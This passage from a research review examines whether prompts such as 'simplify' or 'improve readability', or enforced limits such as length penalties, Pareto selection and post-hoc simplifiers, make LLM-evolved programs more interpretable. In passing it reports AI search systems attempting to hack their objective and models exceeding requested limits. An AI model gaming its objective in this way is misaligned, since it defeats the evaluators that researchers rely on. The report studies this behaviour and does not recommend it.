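| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |

A content filter cut off nine of the Fable 5.1 briefs, which lowers that model's average. The 30 briefs that GPT-6 Astra wrote without a cap averaged 7,084 words, so the cap clearly affected the length of its briefs. One Claude model never went over the cap and one OpenAI model did so more than half the time, so the results for the three-feature limit don't show that Claude models in general ignore numerical limits. Keeping a brief under 3,000 words is also easier in one respect than limiting an evolving program, because no evaluator rewards the extra words.

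For code, how well such requests work may depend on the size of the project. The request to preserve existing code worked well on the short functions of Zhu, Lim and Kan, which averaged about ten lines. In whole software projects, asking for minimal changes barely helps, according to earlier research cited in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). In *Refine After Generation* (2026), cleaning up the code after it was finished worked better, reducing the average excess in changed lines from 242% to 4% without making the solutions less correct. Many evolved programs are longer than those short functions but much smaller than a software project, so neither prompting result applies to them directly.

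A model could comply with a strict line limit by leaving out tests and keeping unnecessary code. Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 successful bug fixes by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unnecessary if the fix still passed. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but most of the additional edits were tests and documentation. On average, only 11% of the blocks of program code in a fix were unnecessary by this measure, slightly less than in the developers' own fixes.

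## Does asking for simple or readable code make it understandable?

A script can count lines of code, but it cannot check whether the code is simple, readable or intuitive. A prompt that asks for these qualities can fail even if the model tries to comply. The code may not change as intended, the change may lower the score, or people may understand the new code no better than the old. Several studies measure the code and the score, but hardly any test whether people understand the code better.

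### Simplifying one program at a time

In a full run, the effect of an instruction is hard to separate from the effect of selection. Simonides (2026), in *Prompting strategies for mutation and crossover operators in LLM based evolutionary algorithms*, a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, therefore tested instructions on single rewrites. He took programs from finished LLaMEA runs on black-box optimisation, had a model rewrite each one under one instruction, and compared the child with its parent. He made about 300 such comparisons per instruction.

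The basic instruction asked the model to refine the algorithm's strategy to improve it. The simplifying instruction was "Refine and simplify the selected algorithm to improve it." Scores run from 0 to 1, and a program that fails scores 0.

| Model | Instruction | Change in tokens | Change in cyclomatic complexity | Working parents with a broken child | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
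| Gemini 2.0 Flash | improve | +36.6% | +34.1% | 47.7% | −0.231 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | simplify | −4.8% | −5.8% | 17.5% | +0.007 |
| Qwen3-Coder | improve | +66.5% | +99.4% | 58.7% | −0.218 |
| Qwen3-Coder | simplify | +16.6% | +33.0% | 20.8% | −0.030 |

The instruction to simplify made Gemini's code slightly shorter. Qwen's code still grew, but far less than under the basic instruction. The figures for the basic instruction include children that a search would reject, so selection after the rewrite cannot explain the growth. These figures may overstate the growth somewhat, because a doubling in length counts as +100% and a halving as only −50%.

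The instruction to simplify seems to have lowered scores very little on average, but its effect differed between weak and strong parents. The average gives equal weight to each range of parent scores, and the weakest parents had little to lose. With Gemini, simplifying raised the weakest parents' scores by 0.222 but lowered the scores of parents between 0.62 and 0.75 by 0.166. The basic instruction lowered the scores of those stronger parents by 0.333. Part of the advantage of simplifying probably comes from breaking fewer programs. Simonides calls it the strongest instruction for changing a single parent, although with Gemini a request to correct any mistakes had a slightly better average (+0.027).

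The advantage disappeared in 48 full runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, where simplifying produced a new best program in 1.05% of attempts, compared with 1.69% for the basic instruction. An instruction to simplify and recombine two parents did best of the ten, at 3.60%. Simonides suggests this happened because repeated simplification leaves less to remove, whereas some parents in the one-step test came from runs that had never used simplification.

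In the one-step test, even the two-parent version made code 19% to 21% longer than the average parent, while a request just to combine two parents made it 44% to 52% longer. The thesis gives no code sizes for the full runs, so it is unclear whether the final programs were any shorter. It also doesn't test whether people found simplified programs easier to explain.

### Asking for more or less of a measured feature

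"Simplify" leaves the model to decide what to change. van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2026), in *LLaMEA-SAGE*, replace it with a request about one measured feature of the code. Their aim is a higher score, so the request can be for more complexity as well as less. The system works as follows:

1. It measures each program's features, including token count, number of parameters, cyclomatic complexity and the depth of the syntax tree.
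2. It stores these features with the program's score.
3. Once it has enough programs (eight in the first experiment), it trains a second model, called a surrogate, to predict scores from the features alone.
4. It uses SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, to calculate how much each feature contributes to the prediction for the parent program.
5. It picks the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, and adds a sentence to the mutation prompt asking for more or less of it.

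SHAP splits the prediction into a baseline $\phi_0$ and one contribution $\phi_j$ per feature:

$$\hat f = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j.$$

Suppose the baseline is 0.60, cyclomatic complexity contributes +0.05, token count −0.02 and the number of parameters +0.01. The predicted score is 0.64, and the prompt will mention complexity because it contributes the most.

The sign of the contribution determines whether the prompt asks for an increase or a decrease, which is a weak point in the method. A positive sign means that the parent's current complexity raises its predicted score. This happens when complex programs score well and the parent is complex, but also when simple programs score well and the parent is simple. The right advice is to add complexity in the first case and avoid adding it in the second, but the sign is positive in both. Van Stein and colleagues do not claim that the features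 cause good scores, and argue that even noisy advice can help early in a search.

GPT-5 Mini wrote the code, given the advice and one of two mutation prompts. The code feature that the advice targeted mostly moved in the requested direction when the prompt was to refine the parent, but the advice had no visible effect when the prompt was to write a completely new algorithm.

This is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. The advice was almost always to increase something, and in the plotted runs, refinements usually raised complexity anyway, while new algorithms usually lowered it. Some of the matches would therefore have occurred without the advice. A fair comparison would measure how often the same feature rises under the same refinement prompt with no advice. In one plotted example, complexity did vary more with the advice than without it.

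On five test functions, searches with the advice improved faster at first, but after 200 programs they scored about the same as searches without it. On a larger and more varied set of functions, the average score with advice after 50 programs was higher than the average without it after 200. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.44 for both). With only five pairs of runs, though, the experiment was too small to settle the question, because the test could not have given a p-value below 0.06 even if the search with advice had done better in all five.

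The advice also favored more complex code, most often targeting total cyclomatic complexity and total number of parameters. The researchers warn that this preference may be specific to their benchmark. The same method could be used to request less complexity whenever the score allowed it, but that would not guarantee an interpretable program, since c14 already has the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity.

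*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) measures complexity after the search instead. The researchers had AlphaEvolve write programs that model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They compared the programs by fit to the data and by Halstead effort, then studied the simplest ones that fitted well instead of the best-fitting ones. This works only if the search happens to produce a simple program that also fits well. They treat even those programs as hypotheses about how players decide, not as established explanations.

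### Five rounds of readability requests

The largest experiment on readability prompts used ordinary code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines from a public collection of textbook algorithms. They asked GPT-5.1 to "Refactor this code for improved readability" for five rounds, each in a fresh session and starting from the previous round's result. They repeated this with two altered copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. They also tested two other prompts, one emphasizing names and the other comments. In total, the model produced 10,350 versions.

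With the general prompt, the model made most of its changes early, leaving 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round and 92% in the fifth. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, and its number of methods (Java's named functions) rose from about three to six. Nearly all the comments inside the code disappeared.

Asking for readability made the code about a quarter longer. Splitting a long function into short named ones can make each step easier to follow, but the reader has to work out how more pieces fit together. Losing comments is also a risk, because a comment may be the only explanation of why a constant has its value.

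When the prompt emphasized names, the structure of the files changed little, but the model kept renaming elements. In the original files, about 20% of lines still had renamed elements in the later rounds, and the model sometimes switched back and forth between similar names. In an evolutionary search, this would make programs harder to trace, since a line could differ from its ancestor without doing anything new. When the prompt emphasized comments, most of the changes came in the first round.

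The rewrites rarely broke the code. Existing tests were usable for 154 files, and 98.2% of nearly 59,500 test runs passed. The pass rate fell by less than 1% per round, and failures typically involved unusual inputs, such as empty ones. A search could rerun its evaluator after each readability rewrite, but this would miss errors on inputs the evaluator does not test.

Peitek and colleagues did not measure whether the code had become more readable, although their spot checks suggested that the new names suited the code. Evolved programs may also be harder to improve by renaming. A textbook sorting method has a known purpose, and the model could find sensible names for its parts even when the researchers had removed the originals. Clearer names in c14 would help a reader see that it subtracts the previous bin's score, but they would not explain why.

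### Asking for comments

Code comments can help the evolutionary search itself. *LEAR* (Gurkan, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2025) evolved rules for ten simulated agents that gather food. In a harder environment the agents also had to avoid poison, and in another they collected valuables and lost points for the weight they carried until they reached a chest. In each of 300 generations, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the rule of one successful agent, and the new agent replaced the least successful one. Some prompts told the model to add comments explaining the strategy and logic of its code.

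Prompts that asked for comments led to the highest scores in all three environments, over five runs per setting. The researchers had expected comments to help because the model can read the strategy in them when it next rewrites the program, instead of inferring it from the code. Writing a comment might also help the model plan the next line. Deleting the comments before each new prompt would separate these explanations, since any remaining benefit would have to come from the planning.

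Gurkan and colleagues then examined the best agents and judged their comments relevant and accurate. For instance, the comment "Check if there is food in front" accompanies a line that checks whether item 2 in a list of sensor readings is nonzero. The comment makes the line more readable by identifying what item 2 measures, but it doesn't explain why the whole rule gathers more food than competing rules.

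The researchers checked only the best agents, and no outside readers took part. A wrong comment can survive selection, as an inaccurate thought can in EoH, and could then mislead both people and the model that writes the next version.

The most readable format, tested in another set of runs, performed worst. The model rewrote a plain-English description of each rule and then translated it into code. It often mistranslated phrases such as "If food is detected to the left", using a variable that did not exist instead of checking the left sensor. Agents whose code still contained errors after two repair attempts did nothing, so their descriptions were clear but did not match their behaviour.

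### Style requests and domain concepts

"Prefer an intuitive rule" is vaguer still, because what is intuitive depends on the reader. A rule that looks natural to a scheduling expert may puzzle a programmer. Small changes in wording may also matter. In the experiment on mutation without selection, Gurkan and colleagues found that the model went through an average of 6 program structures when asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" and 16 when asked for a program that had been "slightly restructured". Neither prompt was about clarity, but the gap suggests that a style request that works may fail when it is slightly reworded.

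Unlike a style request, a prompt that names an idea from the problem can give readers a reason for what the code does. For bin packing, the prompt could say "avoid leaving gaps too small for any later item". A reader could then look for that idea in the code, and a threshold of 20 would have an obvious meaning if the smallest item had size 20.

Most evidence on expert guidance is about its effect on scores, and the results are mixed. Expert hints helped ShinkaEvolve pack circles but did not help Seleznyov and colleagues detect false claims. In the week-long trial of *EvoMaestro*, the expert noticed that two network-routing programs used complementary methods and had the system merge them. The score rose from about 44,500 to 45,000, and the best program later reached 45,800. The trial did not include a run without his suggestions for comparison.

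Georgiev and colleagues provide indirect evidence about whether evolved programs can be understood. Besides evolving search programs, they used AlphaEvolve in a generalizer mode, where it must write a program that solves the problem for every size $n$. The evaluator scores the program over a range of sizes. One construction from this mode inspired a separate mathematical paper. For another, the AI system Deep Think derived a proof and an exact formula for the construction's size, and a second system, AlphaProof, formalised the proof so that a computer could check it.

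Generalizer mode changes the mathematical task, not the requested coding style, which supports the view that the task matters more than instructions about how the code should look. Ellenberg and colleagues made a similar change when they asked for a general construction instead of short code. However, these examples do not show how much the prompt's wording contributed, because the evaluator changed in both cases too. A program that works for every $n$ also has to contain some regular pattern, which may make it easier to explain regardless of the wording.

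Expert guidance can also make programs harder to understand. The kissing number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, experts at Google learned that AlphaEvolve did better on this problem when they asked for a time-limited search that improves a set of points than when they asked for the points directly. This guidance raises the score by leading AlphaEvolve to write the kind of search program that Georgiev and colleagues find hard to interpret.

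Bäuerle and colleagues' interface partly makes up for this, because the assistant that sets up an experiment also writes code to visualize the results.

### A test with readers

We found no published study in which people predict or explain the behaviour of programs evolved under different prompts. The EvoMaestro user study compared two interfaces, and participants rated their own understanding. Herrmann and Pallez borrow a definition of interpretability that requires users to predict results correctly and efficiently, so a better test would record both accuracy and time.

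Online bin packing would suit such a test. Every run would start from BestFit and use the same language model, training sequences and number of rewrites. Only one sentence of the prompt would change:

| Condition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Control | a neutral sentence of similar length |
| Simplicity | simplify the rule where possible |
| Readability | use clear names and structure |
| Comments | explain in comments why each step helps |
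| Intuition | prefer an intuitive rule |
| Domain concept | avoid gaps too small for any later item |

Each request would need several wordings, in case paraphrases have different effects. The researchers would use validation cases to choose one program from each run, then measure its length, Halstead effort and score on new sequences.

Each reader would study one program and a description of the item sizes, then predict which bin the program would choose for a new item. Someone who assumed that the program behaved like BestFit would often be right. The main measure should therefore be accuracy on the questions where the program and BestFit disagree, with other questions mixed in so that readers cannot rule out BestFit's choice. A time limit would stop them from working out every score by hand. Another group would answer without seeing any code, to measure how accurate guessing is.

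Readers should also answer questions that require an explanation of the rule, such as whether the program would still beat BestFit if the smallest item were half as large, or which line someone could delete without changing any choice. The researchers can find the correct answers by running the program. Half of the readers assigned commented programs should see them with the comments removed. If they do as well as the other half, any benefit of these programs doesn't come from the comments themselves.

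The number of programs matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose readers answer 60% of the questions correctly in the control condition and 80% in another. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 80 independent answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But answers about the same program tend to be right or wrong together. With 20 answers per program and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of

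$$1 + (20-1)\times 0.1 = 2.9,$$

to about 230 answers, or 12 programs from 12 separate runs. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 50 runs per condition. Oved and colleagues ran each of their methods forty times on every task, so the smaller version is well within reach.

The study would have to report both prediction accuracy and the packing score. If a prompt made the model leave BestFit unchanged, almost everyone could predict what the program would do, but its packing would not improve.

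## Do limits enforced outside the prompt work better?

Asking for short or simple code in the prompt works only if the model complies and selection does not reward programs that violate the request. A search can also constrain programs directly by subtracting points for length, keeping simple programs alongside high-scoring ones, limiting what the model may write, or simplifying each program after the model rewrites it. These constraints hold whatever the model does, but each controls something countable, such as the number of lines, which only partly reflects whether people can understand the code.

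### A penalty on length

Genetic programming has long used length penalties to limit bloat. The usual penalty replaces a program's fitness $f$ with $f - c\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the program's length. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), a constant $c$ gives only partial control over average program size. Recalculating $c$ during the run, as Poli and McPhee do, gives tight control.

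To remove selection for length, the search can use the adjusted fitness

$$f' = f - c\,(\ell - \bar\ell), \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length and the variance, Var, is the average squared distance from it. The covariance of length and adjusted fitness is then $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = 0$. The four programs that illustrated the Price equation have a covariance of 7.5 and a variance of 125, so $c = 0.06$.

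| Length (lines) | Fitness | Adjusted fitness | Total lines if offspring keep the parent's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 30 | 2 | 2.3 | 69 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.7 | 68 |
| 50 | 3 | 2.1 | 105 |

The eight offspring now have 280 lines in total, so the average stays at 35. The penalty keeps the average exactly constant only if each program's expected number of offspring is proportional to its adjusted fitness. EoH chooses parents by rank, so the same penalty might have too much effect or none.

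The penalty does not stop the model from adding lines. If each child of the 50-line program is again 8 lines longer than its parent, the average length still rises by 2.1 lines per generation, compared with 6.75 without the penalty. Raising $c$ to about 0.087 would cancel this growth too, but the 20-line program, the worst at the task, would then have 2.3 expected offspring, and the 50-line program, the best, only 1.7. A penalty strong enough to offset the lines the model adds can therefore favor worse programs over better ones.

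Xu and colleagues describe how strong size control can also reduce the variety of programs and discard useful parts too early. For example, a new stage may help only after two more rewrites, and until then it just makes the program longer.

The formula can also reward length, because $c$ is negative when shorter programs have more offspring. Some searches produce shorter code as they continue. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), raising the number of model calls from 45 to 200 cut the evolved program from 80 lines to 59, while its success rate rose from 40% to 70%. A search meant to produce short code should set $c$ to zero whenever the formula gives a negative value.

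Short code can also be dense, because a model can meet a line limit by putting more on each line. c14 has only a few lines to begin with. Zhang and colleagues count only lines that are neither blank nor comments, so that long variable names don't add to the count. To make programs faster, they also prompt the model to prefer whole-array operations over loops, which packs more work into each line.

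The best program evolved by Zhang and colleagues, a rule for choosing parent formulas, is a few dozen lines long and contained a bug. The rule divides the data into 50 small subsets and picks the formula with the lowest error on each one, breaking ties in favor of the smaller formula. On a dataset with 100 cases, the code leaves 10 of the 50 subsets empty. All formulas tie on an empty subset, so the rule picks the smallest one, however badly it fits the data. The datasets used in the search were too large to expose the problem. Zhang and colleagues found it by reading the code closely. The program's short length probably made this easier, but no length limit could have prevented the bug.

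### The simplest program that fits well

A length penalty requires someone to decide how much performance one line is worth. The search can avoid this by treating performance and complexity as separate goals. It then looks for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of programs that no other program beats on one measure while at least matching them on the other.

Take four invented programs:

| Program | Fit to the data | Halstead effort | On the frontier? |
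|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.480 | 900 | yes |
| B | 0.478 | 300 | yes |
| C | 0.474 | 500 | no, B is better on both |
| D | 0.470 | 100 | yes |

The table shows that A's last 0.002 of fit triples the effort. The method's drawback is that the search has to keep simple programs that perform badly, because no simpler program beats them.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) keeps simple programs in another way. It evolves programs that shorten prompts and sorts them into 48 cells by code complexity and how much they shorten the text. A new program can replace only the one in its own cell, so a complex program never displaces a simple one.

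*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* uses the frontier to learn from its programs, which predict moves in rock-paper-scissors. One dataset contained about 129,000 choices by 411 people, who played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots. Four language models played the same bots and made 90,000 choices each. The search selected for both good fit and low Halstead effort, so complexity affected which programs survived as well as which one the researchers studied.

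Fit here is a likelihood, which is 1/3 for a program that always gives the three moves equal chances. Many programs on the frontier fitted new games almost equally well but differed widely in complexity. The researchers therefore chose the program with the lowest Halstead effort among those within 0.005 of the best fit. In the invented example, this rule would choose B.

All the chosen programs learn the value of each move from past rewards and keep a record of the opponent's behaviour. They differ in the size of that record:

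| Player | What the program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | how often it plays each move (3 numbers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | how often each move follows its previous move (9 numbers) |
| GPT 5.1 | how often each move follows its previous two moves (27 numbers) |

Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and the researchers suggest this is because the models represented the opponent in more detail. They also checked the rest of the frontier for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a language model to list the ideas in each program. Most programs that fitted well recorded the opponent's behaviour, and nearly all learned values from rewards. This check makes it less likely that these ideas are accidents of one program, and it would not have been possible if the search had kept only its best program.

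Even the simplest good programs are not entirely transparent. The program for people stores the opponent's move frequencies as a running average, but if the fitted settings give recent moves nearly all the weight, these "frequencies" mostly record the opponent's last move. A reader needs the fitted numbers as well as the code to tell what the program is tracking.

Halstead effort is also a flawed measure of clarity. The remainder function from the start of the report has an effort of about 121 because it first calculates the space left and gives it a name. Written as one expression, `(4 * (room - item) + 5) % 7`, it has an effort of about 57. A search that minimises Halstead effort would remove the named step, even though the name helps the reader.

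The prompt may have counteracted this tendency. In it, the researchers asked for descriptive names and one computational step per line, and told the model that the score would also depend on how easily a fellow scientist could understand the program. They believe that optimising Halstead effort made the programs more interpretable, but they did not test this with readers or separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the prompt.

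### Small functions and hard limits

FunSearch lets the model write only one function within a fixed, human-written skeleton, so a reader who knows the skeleton has only that function left to understand. AlphaEvolve similarly limits the model's changes to marked blocks, but these can cover larger parts of a program.

The inputs to the function can matter as much as its length. c14 receives the free space in all the bins at once, so it can subtract each bin's score from the next. If the skeleton had passed it one bin at a time, the search could not have produced that subtraction. This restriction would not necessarily have reduced performance much, because Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule slightly beats c14 and can score each bin from its own free space, the capacity and the item size.

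If a skeleton fixes too much of the program, the search has little left to improve, as in Dwivedula and colleagues' experiment with eight preselected objects. A skeleton also cannot guarantee that the function does what its designers intended. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, recalls attempts to hack the objective, even though FunSearch evolves only a small part of the program.

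A search can also count some element of each new program, such as its features, and reject programs over a limit before selection. If the count is right, no surviving program breaks the limit. In the search by Seleznyov and colleagues, this would have kept the Claude models' programs with 10 to 30 features from becoming parents, but the researchers would first have had to define a feature precisely enough for code to count it.

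Rejecting rewrites that exceed the limit wastes model calls. If 60% are rejected, the search needs an average of 2.5 calls for each usable child. Rejection can also discard a disproportionate share of the improvements. In the earlier example of 1,000 rewrites, the few that exceeded the limit accounted for about a third of them.

The rock-paper-scissors study enforced a limit outside the prompt by allowing each program at most ten adjustable parameters. The simplest good programs for people and for both Gemini models use all ten, so they might well have been larger without the cap. A cap like this does not limit how a program combines its parameters.

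Other counts are just as easy to evade. One line of c14 reverses the sign of a bin's score if the bin has more free space than the item needs. The line has the same effect as an "if" statement but doesn't contain one, so c14 would pass even the strictest limit on cyclomatic complexity. Likewise, a program limited to three features could merge ten signals into one variable, which would count as a single feature unless the check also counted the variable's inputs.

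### Simplifying after each rewrite

The search can clean up an untidy program instead of rejecting it. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) evolve programs that predict quantities such as population density from satellite images. They note that repeated rewriting leaves large programs with many redundant parts, so they process every new program in two steps before adding it to the population of programs.

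In the first step, a critic improves the program without shortening it. The critic divides the training locations by type of land use, scores the program on each type, and prompts the language model to improve the program on the types where it scores badly.

The second step is a simplifier that uses no language model. Each program returns a list of features, such as the amount of road in an image, and a linear regression gives each feature a weight. The simplifier works as follows:

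1. It draws the program as a graph of calculations and deletes every calculation that does not lead to a returned feature.
2. It removes each feature whose weight is less than 5% of the largest weight.
3. It deletes the calculations that only those features needed.

Mall and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time and measured the error in predicting population density in the area the training data came from and in another part of the United States.

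| Version | Error in the training area | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution, one predicted value | 0.3159 | 0.4835 |
| With a list of weighted features | 0.2906 | 0.4258 |
| With the critic as well | 0.2873 | 0.4184 |
| With the simplifier as well | 0.2607 | 0.3807 |

The simplifier reduced the error by about 9% in both areas, while the critic reduced it by only 1% to 2%. Mall and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features interfere when the model combines two programs, so removing them helps later rewrites. If so, simplification can improve a search instead of making its results worse. But they tested the simplifier only after adding the critic, and they measured errors, not program length or how well people understood the results.

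Deleting unused calculations is safe if they have no side effects, because the output stays the same. Deleting features with small weights is riskier, because a weight depends on the feature's scale. Suppose one feature runs from 0 to 1 with a weight of 2, and another runs from 0 to 5,000 with a weight of 0.001. The second can change the prediction by up to 5 and the first by only 2, but the 5% rule would delete the second. Putting all features on the same scale first avoids this.

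This kind of simplification doesn't remove code that is redundant only in practice. The five unnecessary conditions in c12 are used to compute its output, so only a deletion test would find them. Simplification would also leave c14 unchanged.

*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion tests on whole programs. Its system imitates a neural network that plans delivery routes by evolving a set of small programs that each score the possible next stops. It periodically tests how leaving out each program affects results on validation cases, and removes redundant programs. But a second neural network sets each program's weight at every step. People can read the programs and see the weights, but the reasons for the weights remain inside this second network, which the pruning does not simplify.

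### Requests and limits on the same task

No published experiment appears to have compared a prompt constraint alone with an enforced constraint alone on the same task. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They asked for at most 30 lines in the prompt and added a selection rule because models do not always keep to such limits. The rule penalizes a program for every other program that scores at least as well in the same number of lines or fewer, and the penalty is larger if the two programs are similar.

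Even with both measures, the median length of the best program was 36 to 55 lines, depending on the model and the other settings, so the combination did not keep programs to 30 lines. One reason is that the search returns the highest-scoring program, whatever its length. A rule like the one in the rock-paper-scissors study, which accepts a slightly worse score for a simpler program, might have returned shorter ones.

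The best programs were far longer in the runs without these measures. Zhang and colleagues say that they replaced the selection rule in these runs, but not whether they also removed the 30-line request from the prompt. If they kept the request, it did little on its own to shorten the code, and most of the reduction came from the selection rule. If they removed it, the results cannot separate the effects of the two measures.

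Their prompt also complicates the comparison because its expert advice about good selection rules ended with a request for "clear, concise logic with minimal complexity". Without the advice, the unrestricted programs grew even longer. The request for concise logic may partly explain this, but so may the rest of the advice and the more detailed code template that came with it.

Two more sets of runs, one with only the 30-line request and one with only the selection rule, would settle most of this. The same design would work for the rock-paper-scissors study, which also combined requests for clear code with a complexity objective.

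Prompt requests and enforced limits probably work best together, because a prompt can change what the model writes before an enforced limit filters it. If a request lowered the share of oversized programs from 60% to 20%, a rule that rejects them would need an average of 1.25 model calls per usable program instead of 2.5. A prompt can also include a measured feature of the parent program, as LLaMEA-SAGE does, but the model may still ignore it.

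### Goals without an automatic check

A search can enforce only what its code can measure, and clarity is harder to measure than size.

| Goal | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short code | count lines or tokens | dense formulas |
| Few branches | cyclomatic complexity | comparisons inside a formula |
| No idle parts | delete each part and rerun | two parts that do the same job |
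| No fragile constants | change each number slightly and rerun | a stable rule that nobody can explain |
| Clear names | style rules | names that are tidy but wrong |
| Correct comments | no reliable check | |
| An intuitive rule | no reliable check | |

For the last two goals, a prompt is still the only automatic way to influence the search. Another language model could rate how intuitive each program seems, but as with any flawed evaluator, selection would then favour whatever that model rates highly, including familiar-looking code with a misleading comment.

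A Pareto frontier can narrow thousands of programs to a number small enough for people to judge these qualities themselves. If ten programs remain within a small margin of the best score, readers can try to predict what each one will do, and the researchers can choose the one whose behavior readers predict most accurately.
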